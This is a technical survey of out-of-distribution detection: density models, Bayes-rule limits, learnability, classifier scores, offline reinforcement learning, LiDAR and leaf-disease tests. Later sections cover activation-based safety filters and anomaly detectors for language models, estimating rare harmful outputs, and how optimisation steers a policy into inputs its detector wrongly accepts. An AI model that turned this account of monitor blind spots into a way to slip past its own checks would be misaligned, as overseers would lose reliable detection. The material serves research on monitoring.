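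For example, suppose a factory makes cubes whose edge length x, in metres, has density 2x between 0 and 1. We can describe the same cubes by edge length, face area or volume:

| Edge x | Density of edge length x | Density of face area x² | Density of volume x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

A detector that flags the 5% of cubes with the lowest density will flag those with edges under 0.22 m if we measure edges, and those with edges over 0.97 m if we measure volumes. If we measure face areas, it has no basis for flagging any cube.

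The density of the face area is flat because x² is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the edge length, the share of cubes with edges no longer than x. Changing variables from x to its CDF divides the density by the CDF's derivative, which is the density itself, so the result is always 1. In several dimensions, applying to each coordinate its CDF given the earlier coordinates spreads the data evenly over a unit cube. Every input then has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell inputs apart.

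Le Lan and Dinh prove that other changes of variables can produce almost any ranking. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, changing a single coordinate is enough to make the density at each input equal s(x). For an EBM, a change of variables f adds log |f′(x)| to the energy, much as the classification loss leaves an arbitrary term c(x) in a plain classifier's energy score.

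The problem remains even if the overall distribution is held fixed. In two or more dimensions, one can exchange the densities of any two points without changing the distribution. With a standard Gaussian, one could swap the centre with a point four units away, whose density is about 3,000 times lower. To do this, one makes the data uniform, rotates a small disc that contains both points, and then reverses the first step. So a model that turns its data into a perfect Gaussian doesn't guarantee that the inputs near the centre are the ordinary ones.

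Ordinary pixel values can cause the same trouble as coordinates chosen to defeat a detector. Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all of them shades of black, with about 16 white ones and one or two of a particular dark grey. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) A person would pick out the white pixels as the outliers, but their density is about 0.001, the same as the black pixels', because they occupy a region of colour space 1,000 times smaller. Only the dark grey has a lower density, at 0.0001.

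The argument rests on the principle that a detector with unlimited data should give the same result in any coordinates, as a perfect classifier would. One could reject this principle and hold that some coordinates are the right ones, but one would then have to justify that assumption.

The argument also has an exception for foreign inputs whose true density is exactly zero. Their density stays zero in any coordinates, so an exact model would catch them all. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath make this assumption about house numbers and CIFAR-10. Le Lan and Dinh reply that any Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere.

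### What Bayes' rule requires

Let π be the share of foreign inputs among those that a detector meets. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is foreign:

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [π / (1 − π)] · [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)].

A density model supplies only p(x | ID). If 1% of inputs are foreign (π = 1%), an input with a training density of 0.05 has a 9% chance of being foreign when the foreign density there is 0.5, but only a 0.002% chance when the foreign density is 0.0001. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

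Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) made the broader case against current detectors in a conference paper titled *Position*. The longer version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrates the Bayes argument with three Gaussians of variance 1. The training distribution has mean 0, the outlier distribution has mean 2, and the model has an adjustable mean. A model mean of 0 fits the training data exactly, but the best mean for detection is minus infinity.

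The exact model flags inputs on both sides of zero, although the outliers lie on the right. Moving the model's mean to the left makes inputs on the left look more familiar and inputs on the right less so. We can compute the resulting AUROCs, and also those for outliers split equally between means of 2 and −2:

| Model's mean | Outliers at 2 | Outliers split between 2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
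| −1 | 0.919 | 0.710 |
| Towards −∞ | 0.921 | 0.500 |

Most of the gain comes from moving the mean by just one unit, and the gain depends on knowing which side the outliers are on. If they are equally common on both sides, the exact density is the best possible score. So the example shows that the best score depends on the outliers, but not that a worse density model is generally a better detector.

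### When is detection learnable?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect foreign data from in-distribution examples alone. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), treats both classification error and AUROC. It considers a set of possible pairs, each made up of a training distribution and a foreign one. Detection is learnable under AUROC if a single algorithm satisfies

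(best AUROC in the model class) − (average AUROC of the learned detector) ≤ ε(n)

for every pair in the set, where n is the number of training examples and ε(n) goes to zero as n grows. The algorithm never sees foreign examples.

The Gaussian example shows how this can fail. Suppose the outliers have a mean of either 2 or −2, and the algorithm has to work in both cases. The best detector for each case has an AUROC of 0.921. But the training data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which detector is needed. No score has an average AUROC above 0.855 over the two cases, so in at least one of them the algorithm falls at least 0.066 below the best detector, however many training examples it has.

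The failure here is caused by overlap between the training and foreign distributions. Fang and colleagues prove that such overlap makes detection unlearnable over the set of all possible pairs of distributions. Even without overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. An algorithm could then eventually memorise the in-distribution inputs and reject everything else. Images with 256 levels per value form a finite set, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32 × 32 colour images, so this result gives little practical reassurance.

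The positive results depend on restricting which distributions can occur. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the foreign ones differ clearly in both meaning and style, but that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learnability and shows that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. Non-uniform definitions in learning theory let the required number of examples depend on the case. That would not help in the Gaussian example, where no number of examples is enough.

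### Better fits that detect worse

Li, Lu and colleagues also tested on real data whether better density models are better at out-of-distribution detection. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, using one Gaussian per class and the measured covariance of the features. They then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which contains no information about how much each feature varies or how features vary together. The likelihood of ImageNet data fell at each step, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the standard thousand, rose.

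A likely reason, given in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), is that a measured covariance gives less weight to the directions in which the training data vary most. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A foreign image 5 units from the mean in the first direction is only one standard deviation away, the same as an image 0.5 units away in the second. With the identity matrix, the first image's squared distance is 25 instead of 1. The identity matrix therefore improves detection if foreign classes differ from the training classes mainly in the high-variance directions.

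Normalising flows trained on CelebA faces showed a less regular pattern. The flows with the worst likelihoods were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but the AUROC eventually fell as the likelihood improved further. DiT, scored by its diffusion loss, failed badly on textures and did reasonably well on iNaturalist, as it did in later tests by Lee and colleagues. Li, Lu and colleagues found that DiT could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately, although it had not trained on any.

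These experiments are weaker evidence about perfect models than the mathematical arguments are, because a Gaussian mixture is a crude model of features even with the measured covariance, and a diffusion loss only approximates a bound on the likelihood. The experiments still show that a user can't find the best detector by choosing the model with the best likelihood.

A further objection is that a perfect density model may draw finer distinctions than the user needs, depending on what the user counts as foreign. Suppose half of a photo collection shows dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half shows cats of 10 breeds, with equal numbers of each breed within a species. A model that learns the exact frequency of every breed gives each dog breed a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%, so it rates any dog as 100 times less probable than any cat, and therefore more foreign. For detecting other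 animals, a model that only distinguishes cats from dogs would be more useful.

### The case against classifier scores

Li, Lu and colleagues mostly criticise detectors built on classifiers. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a logit-based score mostly measures whether the classifier is unsure of the label. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution. For example, when they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. A distance-based score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537.

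They used an oracle test to measure how much of the error comes from the features themselves:

1. Take the features that an ImageNet classifier computes for both ImageNet images and foreign images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, using the true labels.
3. Measure its AUROC on new images from both groups.

Real detectors never see labelled out-of-distribution data, so Li, Lu and colleagues treat the oracle's AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve, and call the gap between it and a perfect score irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was over 5% for the largest model, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate the features better, and other features might contain information that these lack.

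Existing detectors scored well below the oracle. Much of the gap came from features that don't help distinguish the out-of-distribution data. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the most useful directions of variation, the AUROC of the distance-based score rose by over 10 points on average. But finding those directions required the out-of-distribution data, and the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist.

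Scores based on logits also let through most foreign images. Across 14 ImageNet models and three foreign datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and over 60% for the largest logit, the entropy and the energy score. The largest DINOv2 model accepted 45% to 56% of ImageNet-OOD images, depending on the score. Part of the problem is that training images showing several objects have uncertain labels. The scores separated these ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

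The usual remedies don't remove the mismatch. Bayesian methods and ensembles measure uncertainty about which classifier is right, given the data. This uncertainty shrinks as in-distribution data accumulate, even though foreign inputs remain just as foreign. Adding a class for foreign inputs works only if its training examples resemble the foreign inputs that come later. A network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters or mice.

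Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of familiar classes under covariate shift. Training a network to be uncertain about a broad set of images can also make it uncertain about unusual pictures that it should recognise. Li, Lu and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance whether a system should flag such pictures or classify them correctly.

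### Responses to the oracle test

Balachandran responds directly to this work and finds that part of the gap between detectors and an oracle can come from a faulty benchmark. In a test on scanned documents, memos were meant to be the out-of-distribution class, but both the network's training data and the detector's reference data included them. The detector correctly scored memos as in-distribution and got an AUROC of 0.326, while a linear oracle separated them perfectly. After Balachandran retrained the networks without memos, the same detector got 0.911.

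The correction does not remove the gap in general. Across 19 clean tests on seven datasets, oracles scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without access to foreign labels matched them. These tests measured how a network responds when parts of it are switched off, so the gap isn't specific to the features that Li, Lu and colleagues examined.

*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, separates failures of the detector from failures of the features. On some tasks, an oracle reached 0.7 to 1.0 while the best unsupervised detector on average stayed between about 0.5 and 0.6, so the features held information that the detector missed. On others, neither did much better than chance, so the features were at fault. A non-linear oracle differed from the linear one by only 0.023 on average and never exceeded 0.629 on the tasks where the features were at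 fault, so linearity was not what limited the oracle, at least for these networks.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) also found high false positive rates. It tested 21 detectors on supervised models, using out-of-distribution images from ImageNet's own validation set. Every combination of model and detector had an FPR95 above 50%.

However, a detector that has no access to the foreign data can't be expected to match an oracle's score. A classifier trained to separate ImageNet from a particular foreign dataset can use any difference between them, including image quality or framing, and may fail on another dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated gain in detection to this kind of shortcut. The gap between the detector and the oracle therefore measures the value of knowing the foreign data in advance.

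### Density in better coordinates

Using density to detect out-of-distribution data is justified if those data are uniformly distributed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows this by extending an argument of Bishop's. If p(x | OOD) is constant, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is proportional to 1/p(x | ID), so ranking inputs by their density gives the highest possible AUROC.

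Whether this assumption holds also depends on the coordinates. Foreign cubes with uniformly distributed edge lengths do not have uniformly distributed volumes, which is why the two descriptions of the factory's cubes led to opposite detectors. Järve and colleagues suggest that suitable coordinates may always exist, but finding them would require some knowledge of the foreign data.

In practice, a trained network's features are often much better coordinates for detection than pixels. Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to a CIFAR-10 classifier's features and computed exact likelihoods up to numerical error. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.869, compared with 0.582 for Glow's likelihood on pixels. With the datasets swapped, the diffusion model's AUROC was 0.731.

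Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, likewise argue that likelihood is "not inherently flawed" and that the trouble lies in image space. They fitted the same kind of diffusion model to ImageNet features from several networks trained without labels. The table gives AUROCs, with averages over four foreign datasets:

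| Network that supplies the features | Density, iNaturalist | Density, average | Nearest neighbours, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 41.4% | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| DINO | 86.7% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| DINOv2 | 99.3% | 93.2% | 93.1% |

In these results, density with good features competes with the best detectors that use no labels. But the same density estimator ranges from worse than chance to almost perfect on iNaturalist, depending only on the features. Two of the feature networks, MAE and DINO, share an architecture and a training set but were trained with different methods. Simple distance to the nearest training features does about as well as the density, so most of the benefit seems to come from the features. The user also has to choose the network that supplies the features, and the density model provides no way to identify the right one.

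### Stating what counts as foreign

Another reply is to use a likelihood ratio, which compares the training data with a stated reference distribution. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the ratio is a principled method rather than a fix for faulty densities. Le Lan and Dinh also favour the ratio, because it makes the assumption about out-of-distribution data explicit and gives the same result in any coordinates.

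Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, express the comparison as an EBM:

p(x | ID) = p_base(x) · exp(−E(x)) / Z.

Here p_base is the reference distribution, and the energy measures only how the training data differ from it. They estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell training images from reference images, with the same small noise added to both. As the reference they used either enlarged crops of the training images, which keep local patterns but lose the overall content, or 80 Million Tiny Images. In both cases they also mixed in the training images themselves. The AUROCs depended heavily on that choice:

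| Foreign data | CIFAR-10, crops | CIFAR-10, web images | CIFAR-100, crops | CIFAR-100, web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 54.7% | 85.9% | 47.7% | 64.4% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 37.0% | 97.3% | 95.0% | 83.8% |
| CelebA | 58.3% | 96.5% | 38.5% | 90.5% |

The web images are usually the better reference, but they contain the CIFAR images, so the method had some exposure to the other CIFAR dataset. Stating a reference makes the question well posed, but the answer is useful only if the reference resembles the foreign data the detector eventually receives.

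Some users want to find whatever is rare, without a particular out-of-distribution source in mind. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026) searches particle collisions for unusual events without simulating any new kind of signal. It defines an anomaly as an event with low density in a chosen set of standardised physical measurements. The exact density would be the right score for that purpose, since the coordinates are part of the definition. Physicists still have to choose the measurements carefully. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) constructs a change of variables that aligns ordinary events with the signal, after which a search for low density fails.

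It can also be useful to know that an input is unfamiliar without calculating where it came from. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on recordings of brain activity. A generative score separated altered recordings from normal ones, and the classifier's accuracy on the altered ones fell almost to chance. Softmax confidence didn't separate them well, but it did reflect the uncertainty of the classifier's predictions. The study therefore proposes using the generative score to decide whether a recording is familiar enough for the classifier, and softmax confidence to judge the predictions on the recordings that pass.

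## How well do these scores work in systems that act on them?

An energy score can improve a system that acts on it, but it probably shouldn't be the only safeguard. In the best-documented case, a method for training simulated robots from logged data, a penalty based on disagreement between models helps much more than the energy threshold. Results on fixed test sets also tend to overstate safety, because optimising actions can lead a system to inputs on which the detector is wrong.

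### Cutting off simulated rollouts

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) using only a fixed log of past behaviour. Many methods first learn a model of how actions change the state, then train the policy on simulated sequences called rollouts. The policy improves partly by taking actions that are rare in the log, where the learned model is least reliable. Small errors also compound from one step to the next.

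Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an energy to stop rollouts that stray too far from the log. Their method, MC-ETM, learns an energy E(s, a, s′) that is low when the state s′ is a plausible result of taking action a in state s. To get negative samples close to the data, it compresses real next states with an autoencoder, adds noise to the compressed codes and runs Langevin steps from there. A rollout then works as follows:

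1. Langevin steps search for a next state with low energy.
2. If even the lowest energy found is above a threshold δ, the rollout ends, and the policy gets no credit for anything that might have followed.
3. Otherwise the rollout continues, up to a limit of five steps.

A low threshold keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour, while a high one lets it into regions where the model is mostly wrong. Fang and colleagues suggest the 95th percentile of the training energies as a default. If rollout energies were distributed like the training energies and were independent from step to step, this default would cut short 23% of five-step rollouts. For the benchmark, they tuned the threshold separately for each task, and it ranged from −10 to 5. They used both extremes for the same simulated walking robot, with different logs.

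As with implicit policies, adding any function c(s, a) to the energy leaves the training loss unchanged. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect that one threshold will suit every state and action, or that the minimum energy will be higher for an unfamiliar state and action. Only measurements can show whether the threshold works.

Fang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.79 between the energy and the model's prediction error on one dataset, a log of a simulated running robot. The test set combined ordinary samples with outliers they made by injecting noise. Such a mixture can produce a high correlation even if the energy doesn't predict the error within either group. For example, two equally large groups whose averages differ by 3.9 within-group standard deviations on both measures would give 0.79 with no correlation inside the groups. The result shows that the energy can separate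 noisy transitions from clean ones, but a policy's mistakes may not resemble the injected noise.

MC-ETM averaged 80.8 on twelve tasks from the D4RL benchmark, where 100 is roughly expert level. MOBILE, an earlier ensemble method that doesn't use energy, averaged 80.0. MC-ETM scored higher on nine tasks, but one task accounts for almost half of its total advantage. EMPO, an earlier energy-based method, averaged only 35.3 when Fang and colleagues reran its official code, far below its published results. They conclude that a model with low prediction error still needs a good way to penalise uncertainty.

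### Obstacles in LiDAR scans

A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in three dimensions. A driving system labels each point as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and it also has to notice objects that fit none of its classes. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a small branch to an existing network for this purpose. For K known classes, the branch outputs K positive logits and K negative ones, and the score of a point is

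ΔE = log(Σ exp(negative logits) / Σ exp(positive logits)).

With positive logits of 5, 2 and 1 and three negative logits of 0, ΔE is log(3/158.5), or −3.97. Adding 10 to all six logits leaves ΔE unchanged but lowers the ordinary energy from −5.07 to −15.07. ΔE therefore doesn't have the arbitrary offset that makes a plain classifier's energy hard to interpret.

Training uses logistic regression to separate ordinary points from artificial outliers, weighting the outliers by 100 because they are scarce. A perfectly trained score would equal log(100 · q/p), where p is the density of ordinary points and q that of the artificial outliers. Because the score is a likelihood ratio, its usefulness depends on how well the artificial outliers represent real obstacles.

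Li and colleagues make these outliers by picking a patch of road, pulling its far points towards the sensor and raising the patch by random heights. This produces compact lumps with a realistic density of points. Training on the lumps gave an FPR95 of 9.6% on the validation scenes, while training on unlabelled points gave 38.3%. Using the lumps with the older energy fine-tuning loss gave 20.7%.

The main benchmark, Spotting the Unexpected (STU), contains recorded drives past objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. Points on these foreign objects are the positive class here, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary points that the detector wrongly flags. Average precision is essentially AUC-PR.

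| STU result | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| FPR95 | 9.6% | 21.7% |
| Average precision | 10.7% | 10.2% |
| Foreign objects found | 49.3% | 34.0% |

The new method's FPR95 more than doubles from the validation scenes to the test scenes. Part of the increase may come from choosing settings on the validation scenes, but the test scenes also seem harder, since the FPR95 of an ensemble of three networks rose from 37.3% to 58.1%. The new method is clearly better than the ensemble on both sets.

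A detector with an AUROC of 96% can still raise many false alarms. In a scan with 100,000 ordinary points, an FPR95 of 21.7% means about 21,700 false alarms. Grouping flagged points into objects helps, but the detector still produced about 13 false objects for each real one it found, if we apply the standard definition of recognition quality to the reported test results. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable. The benchmark scores only recorded scenes, so it doesn't measure how a planner would handle the alarms.

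The extra branch also slightly worsens ordinary perception. On STU, the network's panoptic quality, which measures how well it both finds and outlines known objects, fell from 52.7 to 49.0. Freezing the original network avoids this loss but raises the validation FPR95 to 31.6%.

### Diseased apple leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested detectors on a classifier that sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The dataset has 15,675 images, and the network was a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet. The foreign images showed cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROCs:

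| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score | None | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | None | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| WOODS | Mixed with unlabelled leaves | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |
| Outlier exposure | Labelled | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Labelled | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
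| Extra class | Labelled | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

On cars and flowers, the plain energy score and softmax confidence both perform near or below chance, with an FPR95 of at least 99.5%. These results don't support Shah's description of the energy score as a meaningful improvement. Replacing the softmax with five independent yes-or-no outputs helped far more than using the energy score, without any example outliers. In the original CIFAR-10 tests, the energy score did have a clearly lower FPR95 than softmax confidence.

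For most methods, cars were about as hard to detect as flowers, even though laboratory benchmarks usually treat images that look very different from the training images as easy. Images that look different to a person can still activate the features that a leaf classifier relies on.

Energy fine-tuning was much better than outlier exposure, although the two had been about equal in an earlier rerun on CIFAR-100. Shah set the two energy margins at the median energies of validation leaves and validation outliers, rather than copying values from a network with a different energy scale. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 92.3%.

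Shah excludes the extra class, which has the best result, from the ranking because it uses labelled outliers. This is not a good reason, since outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning use the same 1,600 labelled images. The near-perfect scores probably reflect an easy task. Apple leaves look much alike, and a network trained on varied photographs of other things can learn to reject almost anything that isn't an apple leaf. Images from an orchard would also include leaves from other crops and partly hidden leaves, which the three foreign datasets don't test.

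The features contained more information than the scores used. The distance from a flower image to its nearest training images in feature space gave an AUROC of 0.81 before any fine-tuning and 0.98 after energy fine-tuning. (For softmax confidence on flowers, Shah's discussion gives 0.58 instead of the 0.415 in the results table. Reversing the score would turn one into roughly the other, so a sign error is possible.)

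WOODS, which learns from unlabelled images collected during use, at first lost 20% of its validation accuracy during training because the weight on one of its penalties kept growing. Shah had to cap that weight, which the original method does not do. Shah's study covers one network on one dataset, so its ranking of methods may not hold for other field tasks.

### Unusual activations in language models

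Detectors for language models often use the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that it computes internally while reading a text. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter for prompts that averages the activations of all tokens in one layer. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the class average and Σ the covariance matrix. The filter flags a prompt as out-of-distribution if both distances exceed a threshold. Since the energy of a Gaussian is d²/2 plus a constant, a threshold on the distance to one class is a threshold on a Gaussian energy.

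Averaging over tokens can hide what is unusual about a text. Suppose each token has a single activation, and familiar texts contain equal numbers of tokens at −1 and 1. Their average is 0, but so is the average of an unfamiliar text whose tokens are all at 0. *AP-OOD* (2026) replaces the plain average with a learned, attention-based one that uses information from individual tokens, and reports better detection for models that summarise or translate text.

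Other work uses different density models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes a relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance under a Gaussian fitted to general text. This is the same idea as subtracting a background model's likelihood for images. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compares a newer method with Gaussians, Gaussian mixtures and one-class classifiers fitted to activations on safe prompts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fits detectors to a model's activations on trusted data to detect when the model switches to a different mode of operation. One of these detectors takes its features from a normalising flow.

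*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations instead of fitting a simple density. A detector based on such a model would still need a score, and the choice of score greatly changed the results for image diffusion models.

A Gaussian in feature space can also fail on specific kinds of change. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, the Mahalanobis distance detected resampled recordings and shuffled channels better than other scores computed from the same classifier, but it was consistently worse than chance on high-pass filtered recordings. The filtering removes slow waves, which may have moved the features closer to the average.

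For a safety filter, an input's unfamiliarity can also be a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A harmless question in a rare dialect may lie far from every class average, and a dangerous request in ordinary wording may lie close to one.

### Estimating the chance of a rare output

An alternative to flagging unusual inputs is to estimate how often a model will do something undesirable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in failures so serious that even one during deployment would be unacceptable. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that a failure that is almost absent in training may become much more common when the inputs change.

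Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether a fitted distribution can predict rare events. They estimated the probability that a given token gets the highest logit, using small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight artificial distributions of prompts. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these events even once.

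One approach, called activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's logits or activations and extends it into the tail. The simplest version fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. If the gap has mean −10 and standard deviation 2, it must be five standard deviations above its mean to reach zero, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. Small errors in the fit cause large errors in this estimate. If the standard deviation were 2.2 instead, the probability would be almost ten times as high.

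A better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be even though they are uncorrelated.

The alternative is importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common. It weights each success by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution, so the average is still correct. Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and the Gaussian was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

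This ranking depends on the loss function used to grade the estimates. Wu and Hilton used a loss that is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no prompt that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated probabilities, most of all in the far tail.

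The new method also works with activations. It splits the rare event into a series of less rare ones, so that seven steps with a probability of 10% each give one in ten million. It also replaces the Gaussian with a distribution that has heavier tails. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Some of the new method's worst underestimates occurred because the fitted tail didn't match the real one.

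Activation extrapolation remains attractive because it doesn't have to find an example of the failure. ARC's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but one can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. ARC also hopes to train models to lower such estimates, but training could do this by making the estimates less accurate instead of making the failure rarer.

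### When a policy searches for the detector's mistakes

A fixed test set measures a detector's errors on inputs the experimenter chose, but a policy or planner selects its own inputs and prefers those with high predicted reward. Where the learned model is badly wrong, it will greatly overestimate the reward for some inputs. If the detector wrongly accepts some of these, optimisation will favour them.

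Suppose a planner compares 500 familiar plans with 500 foreign ones. The best familiar plan has an accurately predicted reward of 10. The predictions for foreign plans are uninformative and follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A detector accepts 95% of familiar plans, including the best one, and 1% of foreign plans, so 475 familiar plans and five foreign ones remain.

An accepted plan picked at random would be foreign about 1% of the time. But the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five foreign plans has a predicted reward above 10. If the planner considers ten times as many foreign plans, 50 get through and that chance rises above 99.9%, so more search makes the system less safe even though the detector's error rate hasn't changed.

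In the earlier experiments on noise images, a similar search restored the high confidence that CEDA's training on noise had removed.

Fang and colleagues provide evidence from offline learning by removing one part of MC-ETM at a time. Each score is a benchmark return on a log of medium-quality behaviour:

| Simulated robot | Full method | No energy threshold | No ensemble penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
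| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |
| Average | 92.2 | 85.5 | 63.4 |

When the energy threshold is the only protection (third column of scores), the average drops by 29 points, to well below the 89.6 that MOBILE gets on these tasks without using energy. The HalfCheetah result is especially informative because energy and prediction error had a correlation of 0.79 on the dataset it uses. Fang and colleagues explain that some unfamiliar states still pass the threshold and that the policy exploits the model's errors in those states. The penalty also corrects errors in familiar regions, so these missed states probably don't account for the whole drop.

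An improving policy also shifts the data, but in a different way from injected noise. When Fang and colleagues trained models on logs of random actions and tested them on logs that included expert behaviour, MC-ETM's prediction error rose from 0.002 to 0.074 for the hopper and from 0.17 to 2.01 for the walker. On the expert logs, an ordinary network had a larger error than MC-ETM for the hopper (0.185) but a smaller one for the walker (1.69).

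### Penalties, ensembles and staying near the data

The ensemble penalty reduces the value of actions whose consequences are uncertain. MC-ETM trains five transition models and uses each to estimate the future value of an action. The training target is

reward + γ · (average of the five values) − λ · (their standard deviation),

where γ discounts future rewards and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take γ = 0.99 and λ = 1.5. If the five values are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the target is the reward plus 96.9. If they are 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180, the average is the same but the target is only the reward plus 14.1. A policy therefore gains much less from a prediction that only some of the models share.

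The penalty works only if the models' predictions differ where they are wrong. Far from the data, the predictions may all be wrong in the same way, so Fang and colleagues use the energy threshold. In their tests, removing it lowered scores by 6.7 points on average. The penalty reduces the reward for exploiting moderate errors, and the threshold blocks states where differences between the predictions may no longer indicate error.

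Fang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one. They assume that the ensemble's disagreement bounds the effect of model errors wherever the energy is below the threshold. This assumption fails if the energy is wrongly low and the models agree on a wrong prediction. The limit also grows with the chance that the best policy enters a high-energy region. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a 10% chance allows a loss of 20, when the largest possible total reward is 100.

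Ending a rollout is itself a mild penalty because it sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. This deters the policy only if it could otherwise have expected a positive reward. MOReL, an earlier method, also ends the rollout at unfamiliar states, but often adds a large negative reward.

Other methods keep the policy close to the logged behaviour or deliberately underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. Both limit what the policy can gain from errors, but they can also prevent real improvement. TD3+BC, which pulls the policy towards the logged actions, averaged 99.6 on the three D4RL logs that include expert behaviour, compared with 111.3 for MC-ETM. On the three logs of random actions, it averaged 7.0, compared with 30.7 for MC-ETM, because those logs contained little worth imitating.

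All these safeguards have settings that trade caution against performance. Fang and colleagues tuned both λ and the energy threshold for each task. If they did so by running policies in the simulator, someone with only logged data could not tune them this way. A more realistic evaluation would test the detector on states the trained policy reaches and repeat the test whenever the policy changes.
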